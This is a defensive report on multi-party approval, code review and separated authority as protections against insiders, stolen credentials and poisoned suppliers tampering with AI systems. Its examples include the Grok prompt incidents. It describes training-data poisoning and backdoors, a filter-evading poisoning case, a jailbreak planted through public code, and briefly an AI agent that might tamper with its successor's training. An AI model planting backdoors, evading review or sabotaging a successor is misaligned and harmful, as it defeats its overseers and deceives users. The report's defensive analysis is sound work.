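# Multi-party approval and separated authority as defences against one compromised developer, insider or software supplier in AI systems

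## Single points of compromise and the splitting of authority

Multi-party approval means that a sensitive action goes ahead only after two or more parties have agreed to it. Banks and armed forces have used versions of it for decades, mostly to prevent fraud or sabotage by one person. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. How a language model or an AI agent (a model that acts through other software, such as by sending email or changing files) behaves depends on files, settings and permissions that people can change. If one login is enough to change them, anyone who holds that login can control the system.

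A single point of compromise is a person, credential, machine or software package whose capture alone would let an attacker change or direct the system. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that the party who proposes it cannot also approve it or carry it out. Software can enforce this division by blocking the action until a set number of parties approve, a rule called multi-party authorization, or two-party control when the number is two.

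### What an attacker can change

The ordinary code around a model determines which model answers a request, what text reaches it and which filters check the reply. An edit to that code can switch off a filter without changing the model its developers tested. The system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any user speaks, is even easier to alter because it is plain text and editing it takes no skill in machine learning. One edit can affect every conversation that starts afterwards. In 2025, xAI blamed unauthorized prompt edits for strange answers from its chatbot Grok.

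Poisoning training data is a slower attack and harder to see. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so planted examples can teach it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input appears. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on covert tampering with advanced models, cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) a document, they calculate that some 287,000 poisoned tokens must get through any filtering. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must plant a thousand times as many tokens, or 287 million, which is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model of 5 trillion parameters, hundreds of times larger than any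 in the experiments. Still, a lone outsider has already managed an attack of this kind. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

Model weights are the numbers that result from training. Developers can usually detect crude edits to them, such as added random noise, by comparing the model's error rate with that of saved snapshots. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the approved file with it.

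An agent also has tool credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to log in to other services. Replacing a read-only key with one that can write gives the same model more power without changing its training or instructions. Finally, an attacker may target live actions, such as a single payment, deletion or message. An attacker who can trigger these doesn't need to change the code, prompt or weights, so all three will still pass inspection afterwards.

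### Theft and tampering

Most public discussion of AI security concerns theft, especially of model weights. Information security classes theft as a breach of confidentiality, the secrecy of information, and tampering as a breach of integrity, the assurance that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. A thief only needs to read the weights, and the original model keeps working as before. Someone who tampers needs a way to influence what the system contains or does, and the resulting harm falls on the people who rely on it.

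Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had too little attention. Outages cost companies revenue, so companies already have a commercial reason to protect availability. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. A breach of confidentiality can also enable an attack on integrity. For instance, an attacker who steals the design of a data filter can write poisoned data that the filter will miss.

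### Who the attackers are

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker. They consider nation-states the most likely to attempt an integrity attack, because nation-states have large budgets, stocks of undisclosed software flaws and a record of sabotage against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The main deterrent for them is the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack. Insiders may be foreign recruits, ideologues or employees with a grievance, and they range from junior engineers who work directly on training to executives. Criminal prosecution deters some of them, but they start with legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak.

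Banerjee and Aarne judged that terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed, because limited money and skill push them towards crude poisoning of public datasets. The remaining profile is an AI agent whose goals differ from those its developers intended, and which might tamper with the training of its successor. The two researchers judged that the models of the time could not do this but might be able to in the near future.

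The report leaves out criminals who want money, on the grounds that tampering with a model pays less than ransomware or stealing the weights. That is plausible for a backdoor planted in training, the report's main concern, but much less so for tool credentials and live actions. A thief could profit directly from an agent that can issue refunds or move funds, without knowing anything about machine learning.

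The profiles are also little help in predicting which defence an attacker will face, because a nation-state may break into the network, recruit or deceive an employee, or compromise a supplier. Sorting attackers by the access they start with is more useful for designing approvals.

### Four starting positions

The table sets out the threat model, meaning the attackers a defence must withstand and the powers it assumes they have. From here on, an insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access an outsider has taken over. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program sends requests to another. A dependency is someone else's component, usually a software package, that a developer builds on.

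| Attacker | Holds at the start | Assets within reach | Identity in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue or coerced employee | A genuine login, standing permissions, knowledge of the systems and their monitoring | Whatever the job covers: code, system prompt or training data for some staff, weights and tool credentials for others | The employee's own |
| Stolen developer account | The owner's password, key or open session, usually without the owner's knowledge of the systems | The same assets as the owner, until someone revokes the access; also any secrets the account can read | The account owner's |
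| Malicious API call with valid credentials | A key or token for one service, with no access to the code behind it | Live actions and the data the service returns; system prompt or choice of model if the service accepts changes to settings | The customer or program to which the key belongs |
| Poisoned dependency | No login; malicious code, data or instructions inside a component the developer already trusts | With code, anything the program that loads it can touch, which may include tool credentials and weights; with data, the model's learned behaviour | The trusted program's, or the supplier's |

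Coerced and rogue employees share a row in the table because they have the same access. Their motives differ, and a coerced employee might welcome a rule that makes it impossible to meet the coercer's demand alone.

Attackers can also move from one row to another. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their credentials. The operatives use the accounts to study the company's data filters, then flood public code repositories with text that passes them. The company's next coding model is trained on this text and writes subtle flaws into American software. The operatives never use the stolen accounts to edit anything. A rule requiring a second person to approve every internal change would not have applied, because the poisoned text arrived from outside with the rest of the training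 data. To catch the attack, the company would have had to require approval for access to the filter design or for the decision to admit the data.

### Why a single login cannot tell them apart

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorizing, which is granting that identity, called a principal, access to something. A simple permission system checks the principal, the action and the object. If an engineer's account may edit the system prompt, a request from that account to edit it goes through.

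An engineer who intends sabotage, an engineer acting under threat and an intruder with the engineer's password all submit the same three values. A rule that depends only on those values must give each of them the answer an honest engineer would get. The problem is clearer with an API key, which works much like what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that counts as proof of authorization no matter who presents it. A poisoned package runs without logging in, under the principal of the program that loaded it.

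A login from an unfamiliar country may expose a stolen account, and a hardware key makes the account harder to steal, but neither does much to stop a malicious employee working at their usual desk during working hours. A second approver adds a decision by someone else, which the attacker has to obtain separately. For this to work, the system must count people rather than accounts, or an engineer with two accounts could approve their own request. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) notes that duties have to be separated between users and not merely between principals, because one user may have several principals.

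### Launch crews, bank clerks and the Clark-Wilson model

The best-known form of split authority is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates to the late 1950s. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how it worked for American Minuteman missile crews. Two officers verified a coded launch order, took two keys from a safe and turned them in unison in switches 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The launch also needed another "vote" from a second control center or an airborne command post, so two officers conspiring in one control center could not launch on their own.

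*Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter, requires that the two-person rule be met by two certified people who know the task and can each detect an incorrect procedure. This standard is demanding for AI systems, because a colleague who cannot follow a change to a training pipeline adds little protection by approving it. In the nuclear launch procedure, the officers check that an order is authentic, and only the president can give one. The two keys therefore protect against a rogue officer but not against an unwise order from the president.

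Banks split authority by having one employee enter a transaction and another confirm it, a practice they call maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. *Control and Mitigation* (2012), part of a rulebook for banks, warns that giving staff conflicting duties without dual controls may let them conceal losses and errors. Simon and Zurko give the example of purchase orders. Someone who can both create and approve an order can invent one and pocket the money. If the two steps require different people, the fraud needs a conspiracy, which is much more likely to be exposed. Part of this protection comes from the chance that an accomplice will refuse or talk, and that part is lost when one intruder has stolen both employees' accounts.

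In computing, Simon and Zurko trace the principle to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham, which Saltzer and Schroeder adopted two years later under the name "separation of privilege". Saltzer and Schroeder give bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples, on a page reproduced in *Principles*, a set of university lecture slides (Levchenko, 2017). They argue that once different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys needed for access, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information.

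The *Handbook of Information Security Management* credits the first formal definition of that design principle in computer terms to David Clark and David Wilson, who presented their model in April 1987. They wrote it partly to complain that earlier research had favoured confidentiality because the defence establishment wanted it, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting held that October.

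The Clark-Wilson model protects data whose correctness matters, such as account balances, which it calls constrained data items. Users can change these only by running approved programs, called transformation procedures, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of permitted triples of user, program and data, authenticates every user and logs enough to reconstruct each operation. To separate duties, the permitted triples must divide sensitive tasks among users, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. At an AI company, the weights in service would be constrained data, the deployment pipeline would be the only program able to replace them, and the engineer who certified the pipeline could not use it to deploy a model.

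Clark and Wilson also suggested picking the people for an operation at random, so that would-be conspirators could not count on being paired. But Simon and Zurko point out that the security administrator had to work out by hand which permissions would keep duties apart, and had to remember the rule about certifiers because the formal model did not include the certifier's identity.

Much of the later research tried to make the rule fit real workplaces. Static separation, in which nobody may ever hold both roles, is simple to enforce, but Simon and Zurko consider it unrealistic because people often have good reasons to act in both. Dynamic separation lets the same people hold both roles but restricts how they use them. In the variant Simon and Zurko call history-based, the system records who did what to which object and prevents any one person from completing every step on the same object.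 This suits software teams, where most engineers both write and review changes, because each can approve a colleague's change but never their own. Any version is hard to apply in a small organisation. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device that required an authorizing officer from each of two separate groups for every transaction, and a manager to choose each day's officers. Its documentation nonetheless suggested that small companies could let the same people serve as both managers and officers.

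### Preventing, detecting and limiting

An approval rule is a preventive control because it blocks an action until the approvals arrive. Logs and monitoring detect an action during or after the event. Other measures limit what a successful attacker can do. The main one is least privilege, which gives every user and program only the permissions its job requires. It is another principle on the 1975 page that Levchenko reproduces. For example, an agent that can read a customer database but not delete from it can still leak records but not destroy them.

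How much to rely on prevention or detection depends on the asset. A team that notices a bad system prompt can quickly restore the old one, so fast detection helps a lot, although not for people who have already read the answers. A completed payment may be impossible to recover, so a longer delay is justified to prevent a bad one. Poisoned training data is an awkward case because it is hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when given a full description of the attack and the behaviour it planted. They also doubt that testing a finished model from the outside will uncover a backdoor.

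They therefore recommend requiring multi-party authorization to deploy a new model, modify a training dataset or update the filters. They also recommend tamper-proof logs and continued monitoring of the deployed model. They concede that many such measures slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Least privilege reduces this delay somewhat, because an action that an account cannot perform needs no approval.

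## How many approvers are needed, and what independence is worth

Each approval takes someone's time, so a gate should require only as many as the threat justifies. The right number depends on f, the number of approvers an attacker might control. In a k-of-n gate, an action passes once any k of the n eligible approvers agree to it.

### The smallest safe quorum

Suppose an action needs k approvals from a group of n approvers, and an attacker controls f of them. The attacker can supply f approvals, so k must be at least f + 1 to stop a bad action. The n − f honest approvers must also be able to supply k approvals themselves, so that good actions can go ahead when the compromised approvers refuse to cooperate. Both conditions can be met only if n ≥ 2f + 1. Protection against one compromised approver therefore takes a 2-of-3 gate, and protection against two takes a 3-of-5 gate. A 2-of-2 gate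 stops one compromised approver from acting alone but lets that person block every action.

This derivation assumes that honest approvers are always available and always recognise a bad action. If up to *a* of them may be away, *n* must rise to 2*f* + *a* + 1. Computers that must also agree on which request they are voting on have to solve a harder problem, Byzantine agreement, which generally takes 3*f* + 1 machines.

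Cryptography can enforce the same rule on a secret such as a signing key. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret into n pieces so that any k of them rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The secret is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree k − 1, and each piece is another point on the curve. When k is 2, the curve is a straight line, so two points determine the secret, while one leaves every possible secret equally likely. If n is 2k − 1, which is the n = 2f + 1 rule with f equal to k − 1, the owner can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, but a thief who obtains k − 1 of the remaining pieces cannot. Shamir cites a textbook result that using padlocks to let any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet, but no five, takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

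Shamir also suggested giving senior people more pieces. In a company whose cheques need three pieces, a president who holds three can sign alone. This is convenient but makes the president a single point of compromise again.

The table compares six gates. For illustration, we assume each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 90% chance of being available, independently of the others.

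| Gate | Refusals or absences that block a good action | Chance that k or more approvers are compromised | Chance that k or more are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 59% |
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.38% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.0006% | 97.4% |

Requiring all five approvers makes a conspiracy very unlikely, but at least one of them is unavailable 41% of the time, and staff who cannot get their work approved will look for a way around the gate. Adding spare approvers improves availability but gives an attacker more people to choose from, so moving from 3 of 5 to 3 of 7 triples the chance that three approvers are compromised. The availability figures are also optimistic for a team whose members take holidays at the same time.

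### How often an approver is compromised

Suppose, again for illustration, that each member of a team of twenty has an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%, and the chance that at least two are is 1.7%. If any member can change the system alone, there is an 18.2% chance that a compromised member is able to do so. Under two-party control, the chance that compromised members could make a change together is at most 1.7%, since they may not know about each other.

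How the reviewer is chosen also matters. Suppose one compromised engineer proposes a change. There is a 17.4% chance that at least one of the other nineteen engineers is compromised too. If the proposer knows who that is and can choose the reviewer, they can pick that person. If the system assigns the reviewer at random, the chance that the reviewer is compromised is 1%. This is the arithmetic behind Clark and Wilson's suggestion of random pairing.

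The 1% figure has no good empirical basis. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees in 143 countries and territories, but it doesn't count honest employees and so gives no rate per employee. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in a 21-month period, and fewer than a quarter of the 10,276 responses were usable. The survey misses undetected fraud. It also excludes sabotage by ideologues or foreign recruits, because it defines occupational fraud as misuse of a job for personal enrichment. Only 74 cases came from information technology departments and 15 from research and development.

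In 88% of the survey's cases, the perpetrator had no known fraud charge or conviction, which is some reason to doubt that vetting can bring the rate close to zero.

Its figures on collusion are more useful, though they need careful reading. One person acted alone in 51% of cases, two acted together in 18%, and three or more in 31%, with median losses of $55,000, $125,000 and $324,000 respectively. So 49% of the survey's cases involved two or more people. If dishonesty occurred at random, as in the imaginary team of twenty, only about 9% of teams with any compromised member would have two or more. One would expect such a gap if people recruit one another.

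Part of the gap comes from how ACFE collected the cases. It asked for the largest case, which favours collusion because frauds by groups cost more. Many accomplices were also outsiders who could not have given an internal approval. Fellow employees made up 48% of the co-perpetrators, vendors 29% and customers 11%. Where an employer already requires two people to make a payment, a lone thief fails and only conspiracies reach the survey, so a high share of collusion could partly reflect controls that work. The share of cases involving collusion also ranged from 33% to 72% across eight world regions, so no single figure applies everywhere.

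Uncertainty about the rate of compromise matters more when approval requires two people, because the chance that a team includes two compromised members grows roughly with the square of the rate. In a team of twenty, a rate of 0.1% gives a 0.02% chance of at least two, while a rate of 5% gives 26%. A fiftyfold error in the rate therefore becomes a more than thousandfold error in the result. Two-party control also helps much less at the 5% rate, where the chance of at least one compromised member is 64%, only about two and a half times the chance of at least two.

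### Repeated attempts

Reviewers also approve bad changes by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 30% of malicious changes, though real miss rates depend on the change and the reviewer. An attacker whose change is rejected can submit it again to a new reviewer. The chance that five new reviewers all catch it is 0.7 to the power of 5, or 17%, so an attacker who tries up to five times succeeds 83% of the time. The success rate is higher if reviewers explain what gave the change away.

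Requiring two reviewers lowers an attacker's chance of success on each try from 30% to 9%. Over five tries, the chance rises to 38%, which is higher than the 30% with a single reviewer whose rejection is final. A rejection can't always be final, because honest engineers often have to fix and resubmit their work. But the system can record each rejection, show it to the next reviewer and send suspicious cases to an investigator.

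A large pool of approvers helps keep the gate available, but it can also give an attacker extra attempts. If a gate requires two approvals from a pool of five and ignores refusals, an attacker can ask all five people and needs only two of them to make a mistake. With the same 30% miss rate, this works 47% of the time, compared with 9% when two named reviewers must both approve. One remedy is to let any refusal suspend the request until someone has investigated it.

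### Failures with a shared cause

Three approvers who each fail 10% of the time will all fail 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent. Approvers at one company are rarely independent to that degree. They may have had the same training, rely on the same test results or face deadline pressure from the same manager. AI models trained on similar data can also miss the same problems.

Reliability engineers met this problem in machines with backup parts. Safety assessments of nuclear power plants have found that redundant systems become unavailable mainly because of common causes. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for them. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables every component at once, and that the rest are independent.

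Suppose β is 20%, so a fifth of each approver's 10% failure rate comes from a cause shared by all three. That cause makes all three fail 2% of the time. In the remaining cases, each approver fails independently about 8% of the time, so all three fail together about 0.05% of the time. The total is just over 2%, around twenty times the 0.1% rate for independent approvers.

Almost all of that total is the shared part, which more approvers cannot reduce. A fourth approver would lower the joint failure rate only from 2.05% to 2.004%. Keeping three approvers and cutting β to 5% would lower it to about 0.6%. A company with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on making the existing approvers less alike, for example by giving one of them separate tests or a different manager.

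The model is crude, because a real shared cause might mislead only two of three approvers, and the values of β that engineers use for hardware are little help in estimating it for people reading code. It is useful here because it shows how quickly a small overlap comes to dominate the result.

### A one-in-a-million target

The Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, depends on a root key that computers use to check that its answers are genuine. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps the key at two guarded sites, inside devices that sign data without revealing the key. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) describes two quorums. Each site has seven officers, and three must take part to operate a device. Seven other people hold parts of the key that encrypts the stored root key, and five of them must take part to rebuild that encryption key after a disaster.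 The higher threshold makes sense for recovery, which is rare and can usually wait for more people to travel.

Kolkman (2015), in *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, quotes a design target of less than a one-in-a-million chance that conspirators could compromise the key, assuming that 5% of participants are dishonest. The officers alone fall far short of this target. When three of the seven officers are needed, the chance that at least three are dishonest is 0.38%, or about 1 in 270.

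The other participants could make up the difference. In the *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010), ICANN staff fill four separate roles at each site: administrator, internal witness and a controller for each of two safes. Each role has two people. Suppose a conspiracy needs one dishonest person in each of these roles as well as three officers. The chance that at least one of two people is dishonest is 9.75%. Raising this to the fourth power and multiplying by the officers' 0.38% gives about 1 in 2.9 million for each site, or 1 in 1.5 million for the two sites combined. Kolkman doesn't give the calculation behind the target, but this result meets it.

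The design meets this requirement only if the staff are independent of one another, and they all work for ICANN. If a single cause, such as pressure on the organisation, had a 5% chance of turning all four roles together, the figure for one site would be about 1 in 5,300. The officers are more independent. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), from the ICANN function that manages the root key, requires them to come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with the bodies that run the root. They are also unpaid. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) raised the question of whether even covering their expenses would detract from their independence.

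By the time of that review, one of the original 21 officers and key holders had resigned, and ICANN had removed none for lack of integrity. This is weak evidence that dishonesty is rare. If 5% of such people were dishonest, a group of 21 would still include none of them 34% of the time, and ICANN could remove only those it detected.

The devices and the officers' smart cards are in the same building, and Kolkman explains that in an emergency ICANN staff could drill open the deposit boxes and use the cards themselves. The officers' quorum therefore can't prevent misuse of the key by staff who don't mind being discovered. The officers would detect it at the next ceremony, when they check the boxes and the tamper-evident bags for damage.

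### Collusion, negligence and deception

A larger quorum works best against collusion, where an approver knowingly agrees to a bad action. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three signatures on every cheque, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Each additional accomplice is another person who might report the fraud. ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds in its survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and that employees supplied 55% of the tips.

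Negligent approvers can let a malicious change through without being persuaded to, because they don't look closely enough. If three reviewers each miss 30% of malicious changes and their errors are independent, 2.7% will get past all three. But people who know that two colleagues will also check may check less carefully. If that doubled each reviewer's miss rate to 60%, 22% would get past all three, not much better than the 30% that would get past one attentive reviewer. Asking each reviewer to check something specific, and to record what they checked, should help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

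In a deception, the approvers are honest and careful, but the information they see is false. A screen might show a harmless change while the system prepares to apply another. Everyone who relies on that screen will make the same mistake, so β is close to 1 and raising the quorum from two to five adds delay but almost no protection. The approvers need separate ways of finding out what they are approving. The root key ceremony includes such a check. According to Schlyter and colleagues, before signing a request, the staff calculate its fingerprint, a short code derived from its contents. They then telephone the organisation that sent it and ask someone there to read out the fingerprint of the original. If the two differ, the ceremony cannot continue.

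A stolen account adds to f just as a willing accomplice does. A phishing campaign that captures several accounts is also a shared cause.

### Starting and stopping

An approval gate favours inaction, because no new model is deployed and no payment is sent until the quorum agrees. Shamir pointed out that a suitable choice of k and n gives a large enough majority the authority to act and a large enough minority the power to block it.

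The power to block a deployment does not help once the system is running. Suppose an AI agent starts leaking customer data, and shutting it down requires approval from three of five people, as deploying it did. The leak continues while staff look for a third approver, and if three of the five are compromised or absent, the agent can keep running indefinitely.

Starting a compromised system can do irreversible harm, whereas stopping a sound one usually just interrupts service until it restarts. It is therefore reasonable to let one person stop a system that takes three people to start. If five people are each available 90% of the time, at least one is available 99.999% of the time, and at least three are available 99.1% of the time.

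If any one of the five people can stop the system alone, one compromised person can interrupt the service. At the table's 5% rate, the chance that at least one of the five is compromised is 23%. A company can limit the damage by making a one-person stop lapse after, say, an hour unless a second person confirms it. Restarting the system before then should require the full quorum, or an attacker could immediately undo a justified stop.

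This argument holds only if stopping the system is safe. If a hospital relies on an AI system to monitor patients' vital signs, switching it off could endanger them, so a simpler alarm or staff should take over when one person stops it. One person's permission to stop the system should also cover only actions that reduce what it can do. Turning off a content filter or an activity log makes an attack easier, so it should require the same approvals as a deployment. Deleting the only copy of a model's weights should require them too, because it can't be undone.

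## Second-person review of code, prompts and training data

Most software companies already require a second person to read and approve an engineer's edit before it becomes part of the product, a practice called code review. Companies rely on it mainly to catch mistakes, and it stops a malicious engineer only if software enforces it strictly. System prompts can go through the same process because they are short. Training data needs other controls because no team could read all of it.

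### From proposal to merge

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to add a sentence to its chatbot's system prompt. The company keeps the prompt in a repository, which stores every past version of a set of files. The engineer edits the prompt on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect the product, and then proposes to merge the edit into the main branch, from which the company deploys the prompt. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines that the software industry developed by consensus, lists ways an attacker might get round each step.

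The platform that hosts the repository first has to establish who the author is. Git, the most widely used version-control program, lets people enter any name as the author of an edit, so an attacker could submit one under a colleague's name. The platform should record which logged-in account submitted the edit, regardless of the name on it.

The main branch also needs protection, so that the platform rejects any unreviewed edit. SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, had no such rule, and a contractor with access to its repository added code that redirected cryptocurrency to themself. SLSA notes that a second reviewer could have caught the change.

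Next, the platform looks up who owns the changed files. SLSA suggests naming a group of experts for each part of the code and requiring approval from every group whose part changes. Without designated owners, an attacker can ask whichever colleague understands the training pipeline least to approve a change to it. But ownership shrinks the pool of reviewers, which makes it easier to predict who will review a change. A company can offset this by having the platform pick reviewers at random from among the owners.

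The approver must be someone other than the author and must be able to see what would change. For text, the platform shows a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Changes to other files are harder to review. If an edit replaces a picture and the platform displays only the raw data, the reviewer can't tell that the new picture contains a malicious message. SLSA recommends that platforms render such files in a form people can understand.

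An author could also get approval for a harmless version and then change it before the merge. To prevent this, the platform cancels every approval when the content changes, and someone has to review the new version. This is tedious when the author has only corrected a spelling mistake, but an exception for small edits would be risky because one word can reverse the meaning of a prompt. In an example from SLSA, a company exempts documentation from review, so an attacker can submit a malicious program under a file name that looks like documentation.

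Finally, the platform merges the change and records who proposed it, who approved it and which version they approved. When a proposal contains several edits, one can add malicious code that the next removes. The overall diff then looks clean, but the malicious version remains in the history, where someone could retrieve it. Platforms can avoid this by combining the edits into one before merging. They also have to stop people from rewriting the history, or an attacker could release a malicious version and then erase the evidence.

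### What the SLSA Source Track requires

SLSA version 1.2 made these practices part of a formal standard in November 2025 by introducing the Source Track. The track's requirements page, *Source*, defines four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Every version has a fixed, unique identifier |
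| 2 | Preserve the history of each branch and issue a record for each new version | Tamper-resistant evidence of who changed what, and when |
| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own technical rules continuously on protected branches | Evidence that each version followed those rules, such as passing tests |
| 4 | Require two-party review of every change to a protected branch | Resistance to a change by one insider |

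At Level 4, changes must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. Usually, then, only one person reviews someone else's work. The second option is for changes from outsiders, whose own agreement doesn't count.

The approval must cover the final version, so reviewers have to look again at anything added during the review. It is valid only for a particular context, such as one branch of one repository. Otherwise an attacker could copy a project, get a friend to approve a change to the copy and present that change to the original project as already reviewed. The platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. Reviews "should" cover security, which in the standard is weaker than "must".

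The level applies only from the day an organisation adopts it, so malicious code merged earlier can remain. If an administrator switches off a rule and then restores it, the record of continuous enforcement has to start again. This makes a temporary suspension visible to anyone who checks, provided the platform reports it accurately. An attacker who controls the platform can bypass the rules. SLSA cites an attacker who compromised the self-hosted Git server of the PHP programming language to insert two malicious changes.

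Organisations can give outsiders evidence of their level in a signed summary that accompanies each version. The specification's list of levels that a summary can report stops at Level 3, apparently through an oversight, so a customer who cares about two-party review should ask how the supplier records it.

A larger gap in the standard is that an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review, for instance so that a program can update software packages. Yet SLSA's list of threats includes an attacker who takes over an exempt robot account, and its remedy is to require two people even for changes that robots write. An AI company would do well to follow this stricter advice for prompts, filters and deployment code.

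SLSA also acknowledges that it does not address collusion between two trusted people, reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or authors who disguise malicious code as harmless. Level 4 guarantees that a second person approved a change, but that approval offers less protection if the person understood little of the change.

### Two changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to eWeek, one user had asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to print the instructions it was following. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee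 after Grok blocks results*). The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would help. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the change. eWeek reported that Babuschkin also said code reviewers had missed it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that it got through review before a larger update went live. The accounts are compatible if the employee consulted nobody about the idea and the reviewers then approved a batch of edits that contained it.

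If there was no review, a protected branch would have stopped the employee from acting alone. If reviewers overlooked the sentence in a large update, a better remedy would have been to send every prompt edit separately to a designated reviewer. The instruction was in plain English and named the company's owner, so a person who read it would probably have questioned it.

Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should" because xAI left its prompts open for users to inspect. Inspection led to a quick correction, but only after the chatbot had been answering the public with the altered prompt. It also worked because the instruction was blatant, and users would have had much more trouble spotting a slight change of emphasis.

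The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

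xAI did not say who was responsible or how they bypassed the review, and the right control depends on how they did it. If an administrator suspended the review rule, xAI needed to require a second administrator's approval for changes to that rule. If someone edited the prompt on the live service without touching the repository, branch rules would not have prevented it. The service would have had to reject any prompt that did not match an approved version, as the section on checking what runs explains.

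xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts, though not completely. Willison (2025), a software developer's weblog, recorded corrections to the prompts appearing in the public repository that July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes another failure that month. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had been included in the prompt by mistake, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's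 AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. Willison found that a line xAI quoted in its explanation was missing from the history of published prompts. He concluded that updating the repository by hand was inadequate and recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into service.

By November 2025, xAI's repository included prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The same assessment found no transparency about the system prompts of leading models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so xAI was more open about its prompts than these three competitors.

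The promise about review is harder for outsiders to judge. A published prompt shows the wording but not who approved it, and xAI's statement did not describe the new checks. The July failure came less than two months later, but the checks may have been in place, since a reviewer could have approved the harmful instruction. If xAI published a signed record of two-party review with each prompt, the public could at least tell whether a second person had agreed to it.

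### How often reviewers notice

Experiments on code review give a rough idea of how much careful reviewers miss. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

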